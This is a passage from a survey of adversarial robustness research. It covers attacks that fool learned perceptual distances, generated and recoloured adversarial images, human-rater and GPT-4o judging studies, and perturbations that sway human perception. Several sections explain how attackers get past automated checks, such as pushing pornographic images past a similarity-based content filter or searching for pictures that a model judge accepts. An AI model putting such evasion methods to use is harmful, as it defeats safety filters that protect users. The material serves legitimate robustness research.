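LPIPS and DreamSim are themselves neural networks, and small, deliberately chosen changes can alter their output just as they alter a classifier's. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on 12,227 of Zhang and colleagues' sets of patches, all with a unanimous human choice. They took the distorted copy that a measure rated closer to the original and altered it until the measure rated it further away than the other copy. One attack could move every pixel value by up to about 4/255, and another could change only a single pixel. The last two columns cover the sets where the measure had agreed with people beforehand:

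| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Choice reversed by small pixel changes | Choice reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS, another distance based on a network | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched people's judgements most often and was the easiest of these measures to fool. The 2-norm's results are a rough baseline, since an attacker can reverse any measure's ranking of two copies that are almost equally far from the original. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were invisible but did not ask their own participants. I doubt that a changed pixel in a 64-by-64 patch is always invisible, but it would hardly make anyone prefer the other copy.

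Switching to a different measure does not solve the problem. Ghildyal and Liu altered patches to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, combining a slight warp with small pixel changes. The strongest version also reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those made by DISTS and 26% of those made by SSIM.

DreamSim is just as fragile. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked the reference picture in each set of pictures in the NIGHTS test data. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% when the change had a 2-norm of at most 0.5, and to 0.9% at 2.0. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a 2-norm of 2.0 changes each colour value by about 1.3/255. In a second test, they used changes with a 2-norm of at most 1.0 to maximize the DreamSim distance between a picture and its altered copy. The distance rose to about 0.6 on average, which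 DreamSim otherwise gives to pictures of different things.

The effect of an error in the distance on robustness depends on the error's direction. If the distance is too large, the ball leaves out an invisible change, and a classifier trained on the ball has no protection against it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) likewise found large LPIPS distances between pictures with the same content. If the distance is too small, the ball includes pictures that look different, and training may teach the classifier to ignore something that matters. The crowd study by Laidlaw and colleagues gives some reassurance about distances that are too small, but none about distances that are too large, because it did not include attacks designed to inflate LPIPS. Developers who train language models with learned reward models in place of human ratings face the same kind of exploitation.

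### Distances built to withstand attack

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded with a distance that comes with a proof. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim, using layers that make it *1-Lipschitz*, which means that its output never moves further than its input. The network turns each picture *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*) of length 1, and the distance, called LipSim, is again 1 minus the cosine. Suppose LipSim rates *x*₁ as closer to *x* than *x*₀:

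1. For lists of length 1, the cosine is just the sum of the products of their entries. The margin between the two distances, *m* = *d*(*x*, *x*₀) − *d*(*x*, *x*₁), therefore equals *f*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)).
2. A change to *x* with a 2-norm of ε moves *f*(*x*) by at most ε.
3. The margin can then shrink by at most ε × ‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)‖.
4. So the choice stays the same as long as ε is smaller than *m* / ‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)‖.

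If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.20, and the lists for *x*₀ and *x*₁ are 0.5 apart, no change to *x* with a 2-norm below 0.2 can alter the choice.

One version of LipSim matched human judgements on 82.9% of the unaltered test sets. The proof guaranteed a correct choice on 66.4% of the sets for changes with a 2-norm of up to 36/255, and on 23.5% for changes of up to 108/255. Even a change of 108/255, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, alters each value by less than a third of one brightness step, which is finer than an ordinary image file can record. The guarantee also uses the 2-norm, one of the measures that perceptual distances were meant to replace.

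Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, gave up on proofs and got much better results. They started from CLIP, trained its image network adversarially on ImageNet with an infinity-norm budget of 4/255, and used the angle between its outputs as a distance. They then attacked it and the older distances on NIGHTS:

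| Distance | Unaltered | Infinity-norm, 4/255 | 2-norm, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| LPIPS after adversarial training (R-LPIPS) | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, but here it raised CLIP's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3% before CLIP was trained on any human comparisons. Agreement rose for every CLIP network that Croce and colleagues tried. They hypothesize that adversarial training suppresses faint patterns that people don't use and leaves features that people do use, such as shape.

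NIGHTS is an easy test, however, because everyone agreed on every answer. On Zhang and colleagues' patches, the tuned robust CLIP distance agreed with people 74.7% of the time before the attack but only 29.2% and 20.0% under the two attacks, which is worse than guessing. Both attacks also use norm balls, so the results are little evidence of how the distance would hold up against warps or recolouring.

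Croce and colleagues also tested the distances in a content filter, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. With DreamSim, the filter recognised 95.6% of pornographic pictures, but only 5.4% when an attacker changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 to bring them closer to harmless ones. With a robust CLIP distance, it recognised 92.2% without the attack and 75.0% with it. The filter fails because the distance is too small between pictures that look unrelated to a person, and anyone who wants to evade the filter has a reason to look for such pairs.

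### Do these distances predict what people notice?

Researchers disagree about how well the distance matches human perception, even when nobody attacks the distance itself. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and what people noticed. Fazlija and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues, write that automated measures "poorly predict human perception", and they had people rate altered pictures instead.

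The two teams asked people different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people both photographs within about two seconds, so the answers depended on how much had changed, which is also what LPIPS measures. Fazlija and colleagues showed raters each picture alone, so the dog recoloured grey could pass as real despite its distance from the original. A small smear across its face might look obviously fake even if the picture stayed close to the original. A measure of visible change could therefore predict these ratings badly, even if it measured change perfectly.

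The kinds of change differed too. Fazlija and colleagues used three attacks that recolour pictures and three that rework them with image generators, all without norm limits. They ran these against a robust classifier so that changes within the usual norm ball would rarely be enough to fool it. *Hide and Seek* (2022) compared 24 measures with people's reactions to 23 attacks, and its results suggest that the kind of change matters. In one of its three user studies, 11 measures correlated strongly with how often people detected each attack. The measures did well at rating the strength of changes spread over the whole picture, but none worked for every kind of attack.

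The 0.94 also comes from averages. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average distance for each attack with the share of people who noticed it, which smooths out differences between photographs. They also ran each attack at three strengths, and weak, medium and strong changes are easier to rank than changes of similar strength. A measure can therefore rank attacks well by average visibility but still be unreliable for a particular photograph. This matters because a threat model applies its budget to each photograph separately.

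## Asking people about each image

A fourth approach uses no distance measure. The attacker may submit any picture, and people then decide whether to accept it. An *unrestricted adversarial example* is a picture that people accept but the model gets wrong. Because people check each picture, nobody has to assume that a small change keeps the label.

### A contest with human referees

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest on a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the model's code and trained parameters, and they break the model if they produce a single picture that makes it confuse the two classes. The first defender whose model goes unbroken for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

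Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a challenge in which attackers can submit any image because people check each one. At least three people judge whether the picture contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. Answering "definitely yes" also means that the judge is confident no other judge would answer "no". The picture counts only if every judge is sure that it contains one of the two and not the other. The object must also fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and drawings don't qualify.

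The unanimity rule gives every valid picture a clear label, but it excludes all the pictures on which people disagree. The rules are also lenient towards defenders. A model must label at least 80% of a set of ordinary photographs and make no mistakes, but it may abstain on every attack. A winning model could therefore fail to recognise some birds that people recognise, as long as it never called one a bicycle. This is a much weaker requirement than agreeing with people on every picture.

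Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two changed pixels, and one rotated and shifted the picture. The organisers expected some defences to pass the warm-up without solving the real problem, and built one themselves. It added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1, which stopped both pixel attacks by removing the feedback they needed.

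According to the project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an entry from December 2019 made no mistakes on the warm-up pictures it answered, abstaining on up to a fifth of the set. An ordinary ImageNet network had scored 1.6% on one of the pixel attacks. The page still describes the organisers as checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing. The full contest appears never to have opened, so nobody knows whether any model would have withstood attacks for 90 days.

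*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a later contest that did produce a winner. But Fazlija and colleagues point out that the winning attack still limited its pixel changes by a norm, choosing a different budget for each image.

### Pictures made from scratch

Attackers who no longer have to start from an existing image can generate a new one. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who makes a new stop sign, perhaps smaller or in another font, that drivers recognise but a self-driving car does not.

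Their attack uses a generator, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers and a label, such as "3", into a picture of that class. The attack adjusts the numbers until the target classifier gives a wrong answer, while a second classifier must still recognise a 3. The numbers must also stay near their random starting point, so that the attack doesn't produce the same picture every time.

The second classifier only approximates human judgment, and *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that an image can pass it without looking realistic. Song and colleagues therefore had five people label each image and took the majority answer. The labelers could choose "N/A" if an image showed nothing legitimate. On real MNIST digits, the majority answer matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

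They tried the attack on two MNIST networks that come with robustness proofs. They kept only pictures that the network classified as something other than the intended digit, so an attack succeeded if people saw the intended digit. The success rate was 86.6% against one network and 88.8% against the other. For the second network, the proof guarantees that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause errors on at most 5.8% of test digits. The proof still holds, because the generated pictures need not be within that distance of any test digit.

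When the generator was supposed to draw a 1, people saw a 1 in only 48% of the pictures for the first network and 57% for the second. Anyone who trusted the generator's label instead of asking people would have counted the rest as the networks' errors.

Recognisable digits can still look fake. In another test, people saw a generated digit next to a real one and correctly picked out the generated one 77% and 78% of the time for the two networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues also let projected gradient descent make larger pixel changes until it fooled the networks about as often, and people then identified 93% and 88% of its pictures. The generated digits were therefore less conspicuous than heavy pixel noise, but people could usually tell them from real ones.

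These success rates come from networks that had never trained on generated pictures. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly defends against this attack, because the generator stays fixed while the classifier adapts. The paper's attack, which retrains the generator against the classifier, still worked against that defence.

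### Realistic colours and textures

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, went back to real photographs but put no limit on the size of the change. Their colour attack, cAdv, removes a photograph's colours and recolours it with a colourisation network, which has learned which colours are plausible. The network also accepts hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen places, and the attack adjusts these until the classifier makes a mistake. To keep the result natural, the attack takes its starting hints from regions where only one colour is likely, such as a grey road, and leaves more freedom in others, such as an umbrella.

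An alternative version changed the colourisation network itself, without that constraint. It turned a road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a fish. Another attack, tAdv, keeps the colours unchanged and adds texture from a photograph of the wrong class.

To test realism, Bhattad and colleagues showed people an altered and an unaltered photograph for three seconds and asked which was realistic. If people could not tell, they would choose the altered one half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the best version of the colour attack and 43.3% for the best version of the texture attack. Both shortfalls are small, but each attack received at least 6,000 judgements, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The colour attack's better result fits a remark in *Natural Color Fool* that colour changes usually look more natural than texture changes.

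### Rating how modified a picture looks

Fazlija and colleagues tested such claims more thoroughly with SCOOTER, whose definition spells out what an unrestricted attack on an existing photograph has to achieve. Let *x* be a photograph with one correct label, which the model *f* gives, and let *x*′ be the altered version. The attacker may use any transformation that has no norm limit on pixel changes, and *x*′ must meet three conditions:

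1. **People keep the label.** The label that most people give *x*′ is the one that most people give *x*.
2. **The model changes its answer.** *f*(*x*′) differs from that label.
3. **The picture does not look modified.** People's average rating of how modified the altered pictures look is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for untouched pictures from the same source.

The third condition compares altered pictures with the source dataset, not with an ideal of realism. ImageNet photographs are often blurry and badly lit, so altered ones may be too. Unlike a just-noticeable difference, the condition does not compare an altered picture with its original. It concerns averages, so an attack could pass with a few obvious failures among many convincing pictures.

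The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and eventually paid them £2.70 for about 18 minutes. Colour-blind people might miss recoloured pictures, so participants first had to read five colour-vision test images correctly. They also had to spot the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, one at a time and in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers used six further images to check attention and excluded anyone who failed two of them. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 met all these requirements, as did 346 people across all six experiments.

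The robust classifier that all six attacks had to fool was a ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an infinity-norm budget of 4/255.

Fazlija and colleagues used an *equivalence test* to check whether altered pictures look as real as untouched ones. The test assumes that the two sets differ, and the data have to rule out that untouched pictures score more than 0.2 points higher or lower than altered ones. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here because it assumes that there is no difference, so a small or careless study could make any attack look invisible by failing to detect a difference.

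The 0.2 comes from simulations in which the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 50 raters from their first three experiments. In the experiment with the widest spread, the average for untouched photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 between groups. The tolerance therefore reflects how much averages vary between groups of this size, and nobody has shown that people start to notice something at 0.2.

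No attack came close to passing:

| Attack | What it does to the photograph | Fooled the network | Untouched pictures | Altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours it with a colourisation network | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions using a library of realistic colours | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
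| DiffAttack | Mostly alters edges in the background | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and deforms background objects | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Makes a new picture that vaguely resembles the old one | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

Gaps of 5 to 14 times the tolerance leave little doubt that people can see the changes, though failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove it. The changes varied a great deal in visibility. People were nearly certain that the pictures from Natural Color Fool had been modified, whereas the average rating for AdvPP was between "unsure" and "probably modified". AdvPP also fooled the network on only 8% of the photographs. A seventh attack, designed to carry over from one network to another, had a gap of about 1.0 and succeeded on 3.6%.

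The raters judged only whether the pictures looked modified, not what the pictures showed, so the study assumed the first condition without testing it. This gap matters for ACA, which according to Fazlija and colleagues usually renders the main object abstractly.

The result for cAdv is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where people could barely tell its pictures from real ones. A likely reason is that Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, succeeding almost every time, while the robust network probably forced the attack to make larger changes. The tasks also differed. Bhattad and colleagues gave people three seconds and asked which picture was realistic, whereas SCOOTER's raters averaged about six seconds per picture and had just read a list of things that count as modifications.

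### What human judgement costs

A full SCOOTER study of one attack costs about £215, or roughly 4p per rating. That is modest for a final check, and a great improvement on the prototype in *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), which planned for 690 raters per attack. But it is far too expensive for training. With ten attack steps per picture, adversarial training on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 produces 500,000 altered pictures in a single pass. Rating each one once would cost over £21,000, and training takes many passes. Even the bird-or-bicycle contest limited each team to ten attacks a day because people had to look at the results.

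A rating also gives an attack no gradient to follow, because a person can say that a picture looks modified but not how that judgement would change with each pixel value. Song and colleagues therefore searched with a second classifier, and Bhattad and colleagues with a colourisation network. People saw only the final pictures, so they could reject a bad one but not steer the search towards a better one.

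Proofs are also out of reach, because they need a mathematical description of the allowed pictures. Under the contest's 90-day rule, a model instead earns trust because many people have tried to break it and failed. Hu and colleagues measured once how much change to a picture people tolerate, then turned the result into requirements that a program can check, so they didn't have to ask people about every picture. But this works only for changes somebody has listed in advance.

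The answers also depend on how researchers ask. SCOOTER tells raters to count greyscale pictures as modified, although many people would call them realistic. It also warns raters that real indoor photographs may have odd colours. The contest's judges have to reject a toy bird that most people would call a bird.

The other pictures in a study also affect the ratings. Raters gave untouched photographs an average of 0.92 to 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's pictures and 0.72 alongside ACA's. They also took longer over each picture in those two experiments. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the subtler changes made people suspicious of every picture. Showing raters the original would affect the ratings too, since it would reveal a change like the dog's grey coat.

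### A model in place of the raters

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken. It received a version of the raters' instructions and one picture at a time, and replied with a number from −2 to +2. The last column gives the share of pictures it placed on the correct side of zero:

| Pictures | People's average | GPT-4o's average | GPT-4o correct |
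|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.87 | 1.81 | 96% |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o reliably flagged the pictures from four of the six attacks. It did worse on the two subtlest, missing more than a third of ACA's pictures and most of AdvPP's, and on average it rated AdvPP's as more likely real than modified. It was better at comparing whole attacks. AdvPP's average rating was still 1.3 points below the average for untouched photographs, so all six attacks would have failed the third condition on GPT-4o's ratings, as they did on people's. GPT-4o also ranked the six in nearly the same order as people did.

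Older automatic measures did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight scores for the quality and realism of generated images. Natural Color Fool got the best combined score of any attack, but people found its pictures the most obviously modified. The researchers also compared people's ratings of individual pictures with 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, that score an altered picture against its original. The best measure, TOPIQ, reached a correlation of 0.46 for SemanticAdv, but at most 0.27 for the other attacks.

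An automated judge removes most of the expense. GPT-4o costs about a sixth of a cent per picture, or around $5 for all 2,966 photographs in the study, and needs no recruitment or attention checks. A judge with public parameters would also supply a gradient, which outsiders cannot get from GPT-4o. Proofs are still impractical for a network of that size. The results also still depend on wording, since the prompt repeats the raters' instructions, including the greyscale rule.

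GPT-4o has the same problem as LPIPS and DreamSim as a judge, because it is also a network with errors an attacker can look for. None of the six attacks was designed to fool GPT-4o, yet AdvPP produced plenty of pictures that people found suspicious and GPT-4o accepted. An attacker who knew that GPT-4o's rating would decide whether a picture counted would search for more of them.

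## How stable human perception is under the same attacks

When a small change to an input flips a model's answer, researchers count the flip as an error because they assume people's answers would stay the same. They cannot search a person for weak spots as they search a network, because they cannot compute a person's gradients. But changes built to fool one network often fool others the attacker has never seen, and several groups have tested whether they also fool people.

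### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten image networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Most of a person's field of view is blurry, so they gave the networks an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture similarly. This kept the attack from relying on detail the eye would miss. In the main tests, the attack could change pixel values by up to 32/255, enough for people to notice.

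Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted their processing of it. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People make mistakes even on unaltered photographs after such a short glimpse, so small effects are easier to detect.

Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment had to rule out noise alone as the cause of people's mistakes. In one control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped perturbation hardly affected the networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it, on average, than with the upright one. Another test used slightly larger changes of up to 40/255, and the photograph showed neither of the two options participants had to choose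 between. For example, an aeroplane might carry a perturbation aimed at "dog" when the options were "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the targeted label more than half of the time.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate that the upright perturbations caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the flipped ones, a modest effect.

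Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still give the original label. Their evidence was mostly the pictures themselves, plus an email survey of 13 participants about one spider that people had often taken for a snake. In a later untimed test with cats and dogs, people mislabelled 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones, a smaller gap than in timed tests. Veerabadran and colleagues, who describe this test, suggest that the perturbations may hide parts of the picture that people need.

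If the correct label is whatever people say, none of these answers can be a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the label of the unaltered photograph as correct and assuming that their changes to the image were too small to alter that label. In effect, they compare a hurried observer with an unhurried one. They point out that anyone who wants to fool unhurried people will need a better source of correct answers than people's own labels.

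### Guessing what the machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They told participants that a machine had named each pattern and asked them to guess its answer. Given AlexNet's label and a random one from the set, participants picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on screen, 88% of participants did better than chance, and 90% did when asked instead, "What is this?"

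These last two figures count people, so they are a poor measure of how often each person agreed with AlexNet. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated what the same count would give for blindfolded participants. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the machine. About 26% of random guessers get two or more matches and 37% get exactly one, so 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing.

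The average share of matching answers is much less impressive. With 48 labels to choose from, participants matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this test matched it on at least half of them.

Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random wrong answers with ones that also resembled the image. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which could also look like that. Across ten such patterns, people chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The researchers picked the competing labels by hand to be difficult, so 28.5% is probably near the low end of human agreement with AlexNet. But AlexNet had all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose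 from, including the difficult ones, and was more than 99% confident.

So people can often see *why* a network gave its answer, usually from a colour or a simple shape, and this lets them rule out unlikely options. That is very different from giving the answer themselves. Zhou and Firestone also make this distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Even their "What is this?" test had no option for "nothing", though most people would presumably have said that about many of the patterns.

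Both sides of this argument have used the same set of pictures. Papernot and colleagues found that people mostly still read their speckled digits correctly. Zhou and Firestone showed people 100 digits from the same work, removed the original digit from the options, and asked them to pick the machine's answer. By Dujmović and colleagues' calculation, people matched the machine 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Both results can be true, because a person can read a 4 with confidence and still have a faint idea of which other digit the speckles suggest.

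### Two copies of the same photograph

The pictures in these studies had obvious changes or appeared only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given category. What the photograph plainly shows is the same in both copies, so it cannot decide the answer. The last column gives the average excess over the 50% expected by chance, as a 95% confidence interval:

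| Participants | One copy | Other copy | Question | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, altered to look more like a cat to networks | The same cat, altered to look less like one | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | Something else, altered towards "cat" | The same photograph with the perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
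| 389 | Something else, altered towards "cat" | The same photograph, altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or, in other blocks, more truck-like?) | 5 to 7 points |

The experiments also used other categories, such as dogs and bottles. The designs make up for each other's weaknesses. In the first, people might choose the sharper copy because it shows a clearer cat. In the second, they might choose whichever copy looks more distorted. Neither habit can explain the third result, in which people's choices depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks.

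The bias grew with the budget but was reliable even at 2/255. At that budget in the third experiment, people chose the copy the attack favoured 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

An attack can bias people's choices without changing what they think a picture shows. Someone shown two altered photographs of an omelette may pick the "cat" copy slightly more often than chance and still call both omelettes. When participants named altered pictures one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt that people's labels stay the same under changes of this size.

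This result complicates the claim that people cannot tell the pictures apart. The just-noticeable difference is usually set at the point where people answer 75% of forced choices correctly, and 52% is well below that. The comparison is loose, since participants were judging likeness to a cat and not the amount of distortion. Still, a change of 2/255 does influence people's decisions, even if hardly anyone could point to the change. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that such a small effect could matter when very many people see a picture. They did not test whether it extends to impressions such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

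### From one animal to another

Adversarially trained networks produce changes that affect people far more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed online participants a picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories, such as dog, frog or crab. They made the pictures with several versions of ResNet-50, using the same range of 2-norm budgets for each.

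Changes from the ordinary version barely affected people's answers. At a budget of 30, changes from a version trained against perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 3 led people to report a different category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random clicking. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same budget, had no noticeable effect.

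Is a budget of 30 small? The pictures have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 steps out of 255.

Gaziv and colleagues call this a low norm because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and because people still recognise objects under random noise of this size. But an attack that changes every pixel value by the usual limit of 8/255 has a 2-norm of only about 12. Participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study spotted most pictures attacked at 8/255, so changes averaging 20/255 are likely to be visible in many photographs.

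Visibility does not explain the result, because people can see a change and still give the same label. Random noise with a norm of 30 can be clearly visible and still leave a dog recognisable. The changes made with the robust network were no larger, but they turned the dog into what people called a frog or a crab. Two attacks of the same size can therefore differ in whether they change people's answers.

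Whether these participants were fooled depends on which label counts as correct. Nine out of ten answers were wrong if the correct label is that of the original photograph, but right if it is what people see in the altered picture. On the second reading, a model that still labels the picture "dog" is making the invariance error that Tramèr and colleagues described. The second reading seems better here, because Gaziv and colleagues found the effect largely unchanged between 100 and 800 milliseconds of viewing, which suggests that a slightly longer look would not correct it. However, nobody in the study had unlimited time, and an untimed test would be the natural way to settle the question. If the second reading is right, the lesson is mainly about the size of the perturbation budget, since a ball of radius 30 around a photograph of a dog contains recognisable pictures of other animals.

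Much smaller budgets can change what people see in the tiny, blurry pictures in some benchmarks, as the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that CIFAR-100 attacks that fooled an unusually robust model within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the same direction, though this is an informal observation and not a measured rate.

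Only changes made using robust networks alter what people see, because a network trained to ignore faint patterns changes its answer only if something more substantial changes, and that is often something people use too. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) gives an example with networks that predict activity in parts of the human brain. Changes aimed at a region that responds to faces made pictures look more or less face-like when they came from robust networks, while changes from standard networks left the pictures looking the same. The robust networks needed much larger changes to reach the same predicted effect, so size could explain part of that difference. Size cannot explain the difference in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, which set the same limit on the size of changes for both kinds of network.

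*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) uses subtle changes to visual input to push activity in a high-level visual area of the primate brain in chosen directions. The result is about neural activity rather than labels, and that activity can shift without an animal or a person seeing a different object.

Robust networks still see differently from people. It took roughly twice as large a change to disrupt people's answers as to disrupt a second robust ResNet-50's to the same extent. Reznik and colleagues found that the four robust models they used to make their pictures did no better than chance, even on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same category. A robust network can therefore be good at finding changes that make people see a dog as a frog, and still call many other pictures frogs when no person would.

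### Which people, and how they look

These results show that "what a human would say" is underspecified, most clearly because it leaves out how long the person looks. Elsayed and colleagues got their effect by restricting viewing time. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* also found that people's accuracy on pictures with altered colour, blur or added noise depended on how quickly they answered. A threat model therefore needs different limits for a driver who glances at a sign than for an analyst who studies a photograph.

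The display also matters, because fine detail is harder to see in a smaller picture. Each picture filled about 14 degrees of the viewer's visual field in Elsayed and colleagues' laboratory, and about 6 in Gaziv and colleagues' online study. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may ignore some perturbations only because their eyes or screens cannot resolve them. If so, people's stable answers reveal little about how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail on rotations and colour changes that people see clearly and disregard.

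Whether people notice a change can depend more on attention than on eyesight. In *When Agents See Differently* (2026), 186 people looked at screenshots of a phone app with faint text added near the top, and none of them noticed it. After being told where it was, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and roughly another 21.5% had to brighten or enlarge the picture first. The remaining people, about two in five, had overlooked text they could see without adjusting the picture.

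Even when people know to look for changes, detection rates at the same perturbation budget vary widely, as a comparison of Zhao and colleagues' results with Redgrave and Czajka's shows. For photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports 60.8% correct answers at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

Image changes guided by a robust network can affect people's labels as well as what they notice. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) reversed Gaziv and colleagues' method, altering photographs to make a robust network *more* confident of the correct label. People shown pictures of animals for 17 milliseconds correctly named 75% of the unaltered ones and up to 84% of the enhanced ones. Three ordinary methods for improving contrast and lighting made no significant difference, although they changed the pixels more.

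The researchers then used enhanced pictures to teach beginners, starting with strong enhancement and easy examples and gradually removing the help. The final test used ordinary, unaltered pictures:

| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training | L-WISE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four species of moth | 25% | 47% | 60% |
| Four kinds of skin lesion | 25% | 38% | 47% |

Both kinds of training took less than 15 minutes, yet they changed people's answers about the same photographs. Untrained raters would be the wrong human oracle for a skin-lesion classifier, because a change that looks trivial to them could remove the detail a dermatologist relies on.

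Practice also increases how much noise people can tolerate. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained people with a few hundred noisy pictures from certain categories. Afterwards, the participants could recognise new pictures through more noise, but the improvement was specific to the categories they had practised. A limit measured on beginners may therefore be too low for people who do the task every day, and one person can have different limits for different objects.

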